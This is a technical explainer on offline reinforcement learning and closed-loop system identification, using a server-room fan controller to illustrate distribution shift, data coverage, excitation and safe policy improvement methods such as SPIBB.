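# Improving a Safe Controller from Its Own Logs: Offline Reinforcement Learning without Risky Trials

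## The problem of improving a controller from its own logs

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that derives a control rule from a fixed record of past operation, without running new experiments. It appeals to operators of machines and plants because many already have a controller that works but wastes energy, time or output. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020) point out in *Model-Based Offline Planning* that many systems also log enough about their states and control choices to train on. The open question is whether software can turn such records into a better controller without dangerous trials on the plant.

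In a server room, for example, a controller might follow a trusted set of rules that keeps the cooling fans near full speed day and night, so the servers stay cool but the electricity bill stays high. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so fans at 80% of full speed draw only about half the power. Every minute, the controller logs the temperatures, the computing load, the weather outside, the fan speed and the power used. The owner wants to use this log alone to create a new controller that slows the fans whenever the servers would still stay cool enough.

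### The room as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the room's condition at a given minute (temperatures, load, weather), and the *action* is the fan speed. A *policy* is any rule that maps the current state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The old controller is a policy called the *baseline*, also known in research papers as the behaviour policy or the logging policy. The *reward* is a score for each step. In the server room, it can be the negative of the electricity used in that minute.

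What the owner cares about is the total over time, the *return*. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over chance. The choice of γ matters more than it may seem. With one-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a reward 100 minutes ahead still counts for about 37% of its value. With γ = 0.9, a reward one hour ahead counts for about 0.2%, and a learner with that setting would be practically blind to heat that builds up slowly.

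Limits need a separate signal, called a *cost*, that marks unsafe conditions. For example, the cost could be 1 for every minute in which the air entering any server is above 27 °C and 0 otherwise. A *constraint* caps this cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states the combined problem in its usual form, which is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected discounted cost no greater than a safety budget d.

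Last, a *dynamics model* is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Given 24 °C, a heavy load, a hot day outside and fans at 60%, it might predict 24.4 °C one minute later. The whole framework assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, which tends not to be true in real plants. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of build-up in pipes and vents, which sensors are unlikely to detect.

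### Why the usual method needs mistakes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner repeatedly observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and a new state, and adjusts its policy. It starts with no information about what the fans do, so it has to try speeds that may turn out to be bad. A common method is to take the action currently estimated to be best most of the time and a random action otherwise.

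Bad tries are useful because they correct the learner's wrong estimates. Suppose the learner wrongly favours slow fans on a hot afternoon. It slows the fans, the temperature climbs, and it lowers its estimate of how well slow fans work. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold regard this chance to contradict a wrong prediction as fundamental to improving a policy. The mistake is harmless in a simulator, but in a live room it heats up the servers. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add that such harm is especially likely early on, when the algorithm has learned least.

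Simulators work well for some machines, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name data-centre cooling plants as an example of systems too complex to model properly. They also note that there is often only one copy of the real system, so nobody can run several in parallel, and that slow systems may take a control step only once an hour or even once in several months. Without a simulator, all the training data must come from a plant that has to keep working.

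In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot try out actions. It receives a static set of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) and must find the best policy it can from those. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that they avoid the older name "batch reinforcement learning" because a "batch" can also mean a chunk of data that an algorithm consumes before collecting the next one, and the offline setting forbids collecting more data.

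The simplest way to use the log file is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. In the server room, this would yield a second controller that keeps the fans near full speed. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cloning often cannot beat the policy it copies. An owner who wants savings needs a controller that does something the old one did not, so cloning is of little use.

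### Distribution shift and coverage

That requirement also makes the problem hard. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened under a different course of action. Standard machine learning is not especially good at answering these questions, because its accuracy holds for data that resemble the training data, and a policy that improves on the baseline produces different data by design. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the states and actions in the logs and those that the new policy brings about.

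The shift starts with the actions, because the new policy slows the fans. The states then change too, since slower fans make a warmer room, and after an hour the policy may be operating at temperatures that the old controller never allowed. Levine and colleagues use a known result on cloning to show how fast errors can compound. Suppose a policy learns from perfect action labels and makes mistakes at a rate ε on states like those in its training data. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where the error rate ε no longer applies. If the learner can also collect correct labels in the states its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For a day of 1,440 one-minute steps and an error rate of one in ten thousand, Hε is about 0.14 and H²ε is about 207 (both bounds also include an added constant). These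 are worst cases, but even they assume perfect labels, which the server room's file does not contain.

*Coverage* is how well the logs include the states and actions that a new policy would visit. A common measure takes, for each state-action pair, how often the new policy would visit it divided by how often the data contain it, and keeps the largest ratio:

C = max over (s, a) of [frequency under the new policy ÷ frequency in the data].

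*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses this definition under the name concentrability coefficient. As an example, "slow fans on a hot afternoon" can be treated as a single pair. If this pair would account for 2% of the new policy's minutes but accounts for only 0.01% of the logged minutes, the ratio is 200. If the logs contain no such minute, the ratio is infinite.

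The log may hold hundreds of hot afternoons, and perhaps some minutes with slow fans from winter nights, but no record of slow fans on a hot afternoon, which is the combination that matters. Much of the possible saving is there, because the old controller uses so much power on hot days, but it is also where the servers could overheat. A learner that stays with well-recorded conditions avoids that danger but gives up most of the saving.

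Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, contrasts two requirements for how much the data must cover. All-policy coverage requires the data to include whatever any policy could reach. This is hard to satisfy, and if the data is spread evenly over every state and action, the amount needed grows with the number of states. Single-policy coverage requires the data to include only what one particular good policy would visit. This is much easier to satisfy, but an owner cannot check it directly when the good policy is the best one, because the coefficient then depends on an unknown policy and cannot be computed exactly (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The same survey calls offline coverage "inherited, not constructed". An online learner can collect the data it lacks, whereas the server room's learner has only what the old controller left, which is especially little if that controller always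 sets the same fan speed under the same conditions.

### Two meanings of "safe"

The meaning of a "safe" policy varies among papers on this subject. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "heavily overloaded" and sort its uses into four groups: having the right objective, letting humans intervene, performing consistently, and respecting constraints. The last two cause the most confusion here.

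Some work defines safe as no worse than before, measured by return. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, require a safe policy to perform at least as well as a baseline, and *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) similarly defines safety as a guaranteed improvement on the baseline's performance. Other work defines safe as staying within limits on quantities such as temperature, contact force or battery level. The widely used definition by García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, joins the two meanings with "and/or", which describes the field accurately but doesn't much help someone about to hand over control of the fans.

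It is easy to pass the first test and fail the second. Let the baseline use 100 units of electricity a day. A new policy uses 70, and on hot afternoons it lets one rack sit at 31 °C for twenty minutes. If the reward counts electricity, the new policy has the higher return and is "safe" in the first sense, while it breaks the 27 °C limit every hot day. (The reverse also happens. Fans locked at full speed keep the servers cool and earn slightly less than the baseline.)

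*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) shows why adding an overheating penalty to the reward is not enough. When a single total combines several objectives, a large gain on one can outweigh a loss on another. If the new policy saves 30 units and incurs a heat penalty of 10, its total is still 20 higher than the baseline's, so it passes even though it overheats a rack. A larger penalty would catch this case, but somebody has to know in advance how large to make it. Satija and colleagues propose requiring the new policy to match the baseline on each objective separately.

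Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. On 100 random versions of a small grid world, where an agent must reach a goal and avoid pits, a method that maximised the weighted total often did worse than the baseline on at least one of the two objectives, and more data did not fix this. They also used hospital records of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One score measured survival and another counted treatments that doctors had rarely given in the same condition. A policy that maximised survival alone raised the estimated survival score from the doctors' 64.78 to 97.68, out of a possible 100, but its rare-treatment score rose from 13.58 to 27.64. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors usually gave no vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and a policy of this kind recommended them in 562 of those. These policies were never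 tried on patients. The survival score is an estimate from old records, and a near-perfect estimate is suspect when the policy relies so heavily on treatments that seldom appear in those records.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a weak and a strong version of the second meaning. The weak version limits expected cost, while the strong version sets a limit that every state must satisfy. With an expected-cost budget of 1, a policy can keep the room cool on 99 days, incur a discounted cost of 50 on the hundredth, and still comply, because its average cost is 0.5. The strong version, which requires that the temperature never exceed 27 °C, rules that policy out. Plant owners usually mean the strong version, because servers fail at the temperatures they actually reach, whatever the average cost. But they may never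 have written it down. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that operators often take safety constraints for granted without specifying them, and that violations are likely to be very rare in the logs.

### Two ways to use the file

A *model-based* method learns a dynamics model and uses it to choose actions. In the server room, it would use the file to fit a function that predicts the next minute's temperatures and power use. It would then test many sequences of fan speeds on that function, apply the first action of a good sequence, and plan again a minute later from the new readings. Engineers call this model-predictive control. Other model-based methods use the learned model as a simulator to train a policy.

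A *model-free* method skips the prediction of temperatures. In its most common form it learns an action value, Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q-learning, the best-known version, adjusts its estimates until they satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

so that the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The controller then picks the fan speed with the highest Q.

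Argenson and Dulac-Arnold find that model-free policies tend to perform better but are more opaque and harder to redirect. If the owner lowers the limit from 27 °C to 25 °C, a planner can apply the new limit at the next step, while a table of action values learned for the old objective generally needs retraining. An engineer can also check a predicted temperature against a thermometer but has no instrument for measuring an action value.

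The missing data affects both methods. The logs have no example of slow fans on a hot day, so the dynamics model has to predict the resulting temperatures without one. Q-learning has to estimate a value for the same action. Because the "max" in its equation is taken over every fan speed, recorded or not, one overestimate can spread to the values of the states that lead there.

The owner therefore needs evidence about what happens when the new controller leaves the recorded conditions, and about how much data, and what kind, would make that acceptable. Another year of logs with the fans at full speed may be less useful than one week at varied speeds. The owner also needs an explanation of why accurate offline predictions do not guarantee safe operation. A dynamics model can be accurate to within a tenth of a degree on held-out logs, nearly all recorded with fast fans, and wrong by five degrees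 on the first hot afternoon when the new controller slows the fans down.

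## What a cautious controller's logs can and cannot reveal

Control engineers worked on this problem long before the term "offline reinforcement learning" existed. They call it *closed-loop identification*, which means estimating how a plant responds to its inputs from records made while a feedback controller was choosing those inputs. The loop is closed because the action depends on the state and the next state depends on the action. As Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts explain in *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017), feedback makes the plant's input correlate with the disturbances that act on its output, which complicates the estimate. A plant with one state and one action is enough to show how severe this problem can be.

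### Different plants, identical logs

Let x be the room's temperature minus its target, and let u be the change in fan setting, with positive u meaning slower fans. At each five-minute step, the temperature follows

x′ = a·x + b·u + noise,

where x′ is the next reading. The number a is the share of a deviation that remains one step later if nobody touches the fans, and b is how much one unit of slowing warms the room. The owner knows neither. The baseline uses u = −1.2x, so it speeds up the fans in proportion to the excess heat. Substituting this into the equation gives x′ = (a − 1.2b)·x + noise. The log therefore fixes only the combination a − 1.2b, and every pair (a, b) with the same combination produces the same log.

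| Plant | Under the baseline, u = −1.2x | Under a gentler controller, u = −0.2x |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 0.5 | x′ = 0.6x | x′ = 1.1x (diverges) |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.25 | x′ = 0.6x | x′ = 0.85x (settles) |
| a = 0.6, b = 0 | x′ = 0.6x | x′ = 0.6x (settles) |

Given the same noise, these three plants produce logs that match to the last digit. Under the gentler controller, a one-degree deviation grows to nearly ten degrees within two hours in the first plant and shrinks to about 0.02 degrees in the second. In the third plant the fans have no effect at all, and the log is consistent with that too. (A later section on field trials describes a Google model that did ignore its actions.)

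Even ten years of logs from the same controller would determine the 0.6 to several decimal places but give no information about b. Testing on held-out logs does not help either, because a model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.25 predicts them exactly as well as the true model.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) gives the general form for any number of states and actions. If a linear plant has matrices A and B and the controller is u = Kx, then the plant (A − ΔK, B + Δ) behaves identically under that controller for any matrix Δ. The second plant in the table is the first one with Δ = −0.25. The recorded action is an exact function of the recorded state, so no statistical method can separate their effects.

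The log alone therefore supports very little change. Suppose the owner moves the gain from −1.2 to −1.2 + T. The room then follows x′ = (0.6 + bT)·x + noise, which settles only if 0.6 + bT lies between −1 and 1. If b could be any number, then for every nonzero T, some plant that fits the log diverges, so the log alone is enough to show stability only for the gain already in use.

Knowing b from another source changes this. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) treats the matrix version, in which the engineer already knows how the inputs enter the plant. Data too poor to identify an unknown plant can then still be enough to design a stabilising controller. In the example, if b is known to be 0.5, any T between −3.2 and 0.8 is stable. A rough range also helps. If b is known from physics to lie between 0.2 and 0.5, then under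 u = −0.5x the next state is at most 0.95x, so the system settles for every plant in that range, while u = −0.2x remains unsafe.

### How much variation is enough

*Excitation* is variation in the actions that the state does not explain. The simplest way to create it is to add a small random number e to the baseline's action at each step, so that u = −1.2x + e. The room then follows x′ = 0.6x + b·e + noise. Because e is independent of x, its effect on the next temperature gives b directly. If e has standard deviation s, the process noise has standard deviation σ, and the log has N steps, then

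variance of the estimate of b ≈ σ² / (N·s²).

This is a one-parameter case of the large-sample formula that Hu, Zachariah and colleagues use in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025).

If σ = 1 and the target standard error is 0.05, which would put the first two plants five standard errors apart, the owner needs 400/s² steps. With s = 0.1, that is 40,000 steps, or about 139 days. Raising s to 0.5 cuts the time by a factor of 25, to 1,600 steps, or under six days. The room becomes slightly less steady, but in the first plant, s = 0.5 raises the standard deviation of the temperature by only about 3%, because ordinary noise moves the temperature much more than the fans' small random changes do.

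To judge an existing log with the formula, the owner can fit the recorded fan speeds as a function of the recorded states and use the spread of the residuals as s. A year of five-minute records with s = 0.02 gives a standard error of about 0.15 for b, while a week with s = 0.5 gives about 0.045.

Simchowitz and Foster analyze how much noise to add when the learner must also keep running costs low. Over N steps, noise of variance s² adds about N·s² to the total cost and gives a plant estimate with a squared error of about 1/(N·s²). They prove that, once the estimate is close enough, using it adds a cost per step at most proportional to this squared error, which comes to about 1/s² over another N steps. The sum of the two added costs is smallest when s² = 1/√N, which makes the sum about √N. They also prove that no method can improve on √N growth and that plain random noise achieves it, up to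 logarithmic factors. Their setting has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and no temperature limit, so the result shows how much probing adds to the cost but does not establish that a given probe is safe.

### Variation that is already in the log

Many logs contain some unplanned excitation, and setpoint changes are a good source of it. If the baseline is u = −1.2(x − r) and operators sometimes move the setpoint r, the term 1.2r has the same effect as e. Random switches in r of half a degree either way would give s = 0.6.

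A controller that switches between gains also helps. Suppose it uses −1.2 by day and −0.8 at night, and the room itself behaves the same at both times. In the first plant, the log then gives a − 1.2b = 0.6 and a − 0.8b = 0.8, so b = 0.5 and a = 1.2. Nonlinear controllers can have a similar effect. For example, when the fans hit their maximum speed, the action stops following the temperature, and the change in room temperature during that time determines a separately from b. To determine b, the log must also include times when the fans were below maximum.

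Disturbances such as a hot afternoon don't help separate a from b under this baseline, because the fans respond in fixed proportion to the temperature and u is still exactly −1.2x. Disturbances become informative when the controller has some memory or delay. If it reacts to the previous reading instead of the current one, the next temperature depends on the current reading with coefficient a and on the previous reading with coefficient −1.2b, and the owner can estimate the two separately from the log. This only works if the owner knows that the room itself has no such delayed response, because otherwise the room could account for the second coefficient.

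Hu and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for ARMAX models, a common family of linear models in which the output depends on past outputs, past inputs and filtered noise. Routine data suffice without probing if the controller's order or the input delay is high enough relative to the plant's order. In one of their simulated systems, routine data did not meet the condition, but adding three steps of delay made them sufficient. Even then, the estimates converged much faster with probing that moved the output by up to 2% of its setpoint.

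Their probing method uses the current estimate of the plant to choose each probe so that the output stays within a chosen band. On another simulated system, it matched the accuracy of a standard random binary test signal, which often moved the output by more than 25% of its setpoint. But the method enforces the band with a model it is still learning, and early probes sometimes overshot the band. A plant with a hard temperature limit would need a wide margin at the start.

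Known physics can replace excitation in identifying part of a model. In *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025) study a heat exchanger that slowly fouls. The setpoint is fixed, nobody deliberately varies the inlet temperature, and the controller's gain is unknown. The paper shows that the full model cannot be identified under these conditions. But if the flow rates, volumes and fluid properties are known, the heat transfer coefficient is the only unknown in the plant's energy balance. The researchers prove that the recorded temperatures determine this coefficient even as it changes over time. The proof covers only a simple proportional controller, and the tests used simulated data.

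Some information stays missing from the logs however much the inputs vary. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) gives the exact condition for a linear plant. If some combination of the state variables starts at zero and the inputs do not influence it, it stays at zero for the whole experiment, and the data contain no information about how it would behave if it were not zero. In the server room, this could happen in a side aisle behind a damper that stayed shut throughout the recording.

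Unplanned variation can also mislead. Suppose the operators speed up the fans whenever they know a heavy computing job is about to start, and the job schedule is not in the log. The records then show faster fans followed by a warmer room. Van den Hof and colleagues call an unmeasured variable that affects both input and output a *confounding variable*. Their remedy is to use only the part of the input that comes from an external signal the experimenter controls. An owner who finds plenty of leftover variation in the fan speeds should therefore still ask the operators what caused it.

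### Neural networks trained on closed-loop data

Neural networks can represent plants that no linear equation fits, but the same ambiguity affects them. A group at the Swiss university EPFL has developed a method that builds the baseline into the model, first in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) and then, with more experiments, in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026). The network learns a stable component S, and the model connects S in a loop with an exact copy of the baseline K:

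predicted output = S(input − K(predicted output)).

Meroi and colleagues prove that every model of this form is stable under the baseline, and that every plant the baseline stabilises has a model of this form. Training therefore always produces a model consistent with the one thing the owner already knows, that the baseline stabilises the plant.

To use the method, the owner needs an exact mathematical description of the baseline controller, K. The stability proof also requires K to be stable by itself, with a bounded response to any change in its input. This rules out pure integral action, a standard part of industrial controllers. Finally, the experimenter has to add an excitation signal to K's action and record that signal, which ordinary logs don't contain.

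One simulation used a plant that is unstable without feedback, with 40 training runs per method. In 25% of the runs, an ordinary network fitted to the recorded inputs produced a model that the baseline failed to stabilise. This never happened with the new method. More important for an owner, fitting the recorded inputs directly always produced a model of a stable plant, even with the baseline built in. The new method used the injected signal instead and recovered the instability. Mistaking an unstable plant for a stable one is the same error as taking the first plant in the table above for the second. It makes a gentler controller look harmless.

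In another simulation, the baseline steered a robot towards a target. The researchers scored each model twice, once with the baseline in the loop and once in open loop, without feedback. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The table shows the average scores for training data with weak and strong excitation, both without measurement noise.

| Method | Weak: with baseline | Weak: open loop | Strong: with baseline | Strong: open loop |
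|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, fitted to recorded inputs | 86.0 | −170.1 | 85.1 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary network, trained in a loop with the baseline | 89.7 | −136.4 | 90.1 | 82.3 |
| Baseline built in, fitted to recorded inputs | 95.3 | −27.6 | 92.3 | 83.2 |
| Baseline built in, fitted to the injected signal | 96.5 | 64.4 | 92.0 | 87.0 |

With weak excitation, all four models score at least 86 with the baseline in the loop, but three of them are worse than useless without it. Someone who checked only the scores with the baseline would have accepted any of the four. Strong excitation removes most of the difference between the methods, which suggests that the data matter more than the architecture.

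Measurement noise is another problem, because the baseline reacts to sensor errors and so passes them into the recorded inputs. When Meroi and colleagues raised the noise level from 0.1 to 2, the open-loop score of a model fitted to the recorded inputs fell from 82.9 to −7.0. The score of a model fitted to the injected signal fell from 86.7 to 60.9.

The guarantee covers stability under the baseline, not its replacement. In the earlier example, u = −1.2x stabilises all three plants, so building that controller into the model would not rule out any of them. Boroujeni and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true plant only when everything is linear. The later paper also derives a bound on the prediction error from as few as four recorded trajectories, but it applies to new trajectories under the same baseline and kind of excitation.

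### The price of a logging policy fixed in advance

In the linear example, a week of random variation was enough because the plant had only two unknown numbers. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data a learner needs if it can assume nothing about the plant's structure. Their plant has S states and A actions per state, and it runs in episodes of H steps. Someone chooses a logging policy before seeing any data and cannot adjust it afterwards. The learner must then find a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible, with high probability. They prove that this takes on the order of

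A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes in the worst case, even with the best possible choice of logging policy.

The proof uses a plant that works like a combination lock. The states form a chain. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. The correct action is always the one the logging policy chooses least often, so its probability is at most 1/A. The only reward comes after the last correct action, and it is noisy, with an average of +2ε in one version of the plant and −2ε in the other. A learner that cannot distinguish the two versions will make a serious mistake in one of them. Their logs differ only in episodes that complete the lock, which happens with probability at most 1/A^H per episode. The learner also needs around 1/ε² such episodes to average out the noise.

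With four actions and ten steps, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible action sequences. If each episode lasted a day, the log would contain one complete passage through the lock about every 2,900 years. With ε = 0.1 and a 5% allowed failure rate, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 21 million episodes. A learner that could choose its own actions would try all four in the first state, keep the one that leads on, and repeat this in each later state. It would reach the last state in fewer than 40 episodes and would then only need to measure the reward.

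These figures assume that the logging policy picks all actions equally often, which Xiao and colleagues show is the best choice. A cautious controller picks actions much less evenly. If it takes its least common action 1% of the time in every state, the 4 in the formula becomes 100, and ten steps give 10^20.

The bound also holds when the baseline is good. In the lock, the logging policy almost never reaches the reward, so its return is about zero. The best possible return is at most 2ε, so this baseline is already within 2ε of optimal. Halving that gap to ε still takes an exponential number of episodes.

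The exponential bound describes a worst case, a lock that gives no sign of progress until the last step. In a server room, by contrast, slowing a fan by 5% usually has about half the effect of slowing it by 10%. Xiao and colleagues note that the problem is tractable if either the horizon or the number of states is fixed. With four actions and three steps, for example, the exponential factor is only 64. But in a server room, temperature readings define a huge number of states and heat builds up over dozens of steps, so the owner has to rely on the smoothness of the physics. Some other kinds of simple structure are not enough, because the exponential bound still holds, with d replacing S, when the learner is given d features of the state from which every policy's value can be computed as a weighted sum.

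Another reply is that the bound concerns near-optimal policies, and many owners would be happy with a saving of 5%. This reply works where improvement comes in separate steps that the log can support one at a time, such as running the fans slightly slower in conditions where their speed already varied. It doesn't work for the lock in the result on good baselines, where only one complete sequence of actions produces any gain. The next section covers more modest guarantees, which compare the new policy with the baseline instead of the optimum.

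### Covering everything or covering one good policy

A coverage coefficient describes a particular log instead of the worst case. One version is d, the smallest probability with which the logging policy visits any state-action pair. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that about H³/(d·ε²) episodes are needed. This requirement is even stricter than the all-policy coverage described earlier, because it counts states that no policy can reach. A single such state makes d zero and the data requirement infinite, even though a controller doesn't need data about a state it can't reach.

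The coefficient C from the previous section, the largest ratio of a policy's visits to the log's, avoids this problem when we compare against one good policy. Suppose a plant has 100 state-action pairs, and a good policy spends 10% of its time in each of ten of them. The baseline spends 5% of its time in each of those ten, divides the other half of its time among 50 more, and never visits the remaining 40. The log is worthless as measured by d, which is zero, but C is 2, so the log contains half as much data on each relevant pair as a log from the good policy would.

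A learner can benefit from this only if it avoids the 40 unseen pairs. Many offline methods avoid such pairs through *pessimism*, which means using a low estimate of an action's value where data are thin. Xiao and colleagues object that the field's promising results come almost entirely from favourable logs, recorded by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider an unrealistic way to collect data.

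For a logging policy that picks actions uniformly, they also prove that the ratio at step t (counting from zero) is at most A^min(t+1, S). The lock reaches this limit because only one path leads to its end. In most physical plants, several paths lead to the same state. The log may include times when a heatwave or a failed fan warmed the room to 26 °C, even though the baseline never slowed the fans on purpose. The log then covers the warm state but still lacks examples of the controller choosing slow fans in it.

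In the linear example, an assumption about structure lets the owner make predictions about actions the log barely covers. With deterministic logs, the action u = −0.2x never appears except when x is zero, so C is infinite. After 1,600 steps with added noise of s = 0.5, the owner knows b to within about 0.05 and can predict that the gentler controller would give roughly x′ = 1.1x. But when the room is three degrees too warm, the gentler controller's action is −0.6 and the baseline's is −3.6. This difference is six standard deviations of the added noise, so the log has practically no data on the gentler action at that temperature. The prediction holds only if the fans respond to a change of three units the same way they respond to a change of half a unit, and the owner would need a test or a physical argument to establish that.

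## Guarantees of doing at least as well as the baseline

A more modest goal than a near-optimal policy is a new controller that is no worse than the old one and may be better. Researchers call this goal *safe policy improvement*. In the form that Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) use in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, a method meets it if

P( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

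where J is the expected return, π the new policy, π_b the baseline, ζ a margin of tolerated loss and δ the allowed probability of failure. If the baseline's return is −100 units of electricity, ζ is 2 and δ is 0.05, the method must have at least a 95% chance of producing a controller whose expected return is −102 or better. "Safe" here refers only to return.

The 5% limits the chance that the method produces a bad controller, not the share of days on which a controller does worse. If many owners of identical plants each recorded a log and ran the method, at most about one in twenty would get a controller that falls short of the baseline by more than ζ, and that controller would be worse on average for as long as it ran. An owner who repeats the method for ten rounds, each time taking the latest controller as the new baseline, could end up as much as 10ζ below the original baseline even if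 every round succeeds. If each round fails independently 5% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%.

### Planning against every plausible plant

One way to meet the criterion is to look for a policy that beats the baseline in every plant the log leaves plausible. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* starts from the recorded frequencies. If the log contains N visits to a state-action pair, the estimated probability of each next state is the share of those visits that led there. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities for every pair differ from these estimates by no more than

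e = √( (2/N) · ln(|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and the differences are summed over all next states. For a plant with 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 7/√N. The sum can never exceed 2, so 12 visits leave every possible behaviour plausible. After 100 visits the bound is about 0.7, and it takes about 5,000 visits to reach 0.1.

The method then chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

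maximise over π: the minimum, over all plausible plants M, of J_M(π) − J_M(π_b).

The baseline scores zero, so the best choice never scores below zero. If the true plant is among the plausible ones, the chosen controller does at least as well as the baseline, with no margin needed.

Both returns in this formula are for the same plant, which can change whether a new policy is accepted. Suppose the baseline's return is either −10 or +10, depending on a property of the plant that cannot be determined from the log, and a new policy earns 1 more in either case. A common test compares the new policy's worst case, −9, with the baseline's best case, +10, so it rejects the new policy. Even the baseline would fail this test if compared with itself. Comparing the two policies on the same plant shows that the new one always earns 1 more.

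The best policy can also be randomized. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in one plausible plant and nothing in another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain alone, but choosing between them by coin toss gains 0.5 on average in both plants.

The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even finding the worst plant for one fixed policy is NP-hard. The paper's practical version assumes that the log determines the effects of the baseline's own actions exactly. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and the rest is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. This assumption is reasonable for a controller that always takes the same action in the same state and has done so for years. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline occasionally takes every action, the assumption sets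 every error to zero, and the method treats the estimated model as exact. The safety test meant to catch bad results was so conservative that it always failed in their experiments.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation with a method called SPIBB, short for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping". It has five steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
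2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold, N∧.
3. Build an estimated model from the recorded next states and rewards.
4. In each state, give every marked action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it. Give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the action values for this new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

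For example, the controller can choose among three fan speeds when the server room is in the state "hot afternoon". The log contains 400 visits to this state, and the threshold is 50. The estimated values are negative because they measure electricity used.

| Fan speed | Visits | Baseline's probability | Estimated value | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 280 | 0.70 | −10 | 0 |
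| Medium | 100 | 0.25 | −8 | 0.95 |
| Slow | 20 | 0.05 | −5 | 0.05 |

Slow fans look best, but that estimate comes from only 20 visits, so SPIBB leaves their probability at 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to medium, the better of the two well-recorded speeds. With these action values, the expected value in this state rises from −9.25 to −7.85. A learner that used the model's estimates everywhere, however few visits they came from, would always choose slow fans, for an estimated value of −5.

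With a threshold of 150, only fast fans would count as well recorded, so they would keep their 0.70 and the policy would not change. SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have passed the threshold.

SPIBB also copies the baseline's apparent mistakes. If the estimated value of slow fans were −20, SPIBB would still use them 5% of the time. A variant lets the new policy give marked actions less probability than the baseline does, but never more. It would drop slow fans and always choose medium, which raises the expected value from −8.6 to −8. The variant has no guarantee, because it may drop an action based on a bad estimate.

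### The theorem and its numbers

For the version that copies exactly, Laroche and colleagues prove that the criterion holds with

ζ = (4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ) ) − (estimated gain),

where V_max is the largest possible size of the return and the estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model. If the estimated gain is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

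The first term comes from model error. The square root in this term, written here as ε, bounds the error in the estimated probabilities for every well-recorded pair. An error of that size at each step can shift a policy's return by up to 2ε·V_max/(1 − γ). The returns of the two policies can shift in opposite directions, which doubles the total. Rarely recorded pairs add nothing, because the proof joins each well-recorded action and the copied actions that follow it into one longer step. The log contains direct samples of these longer steps only if the baseline produced the log.

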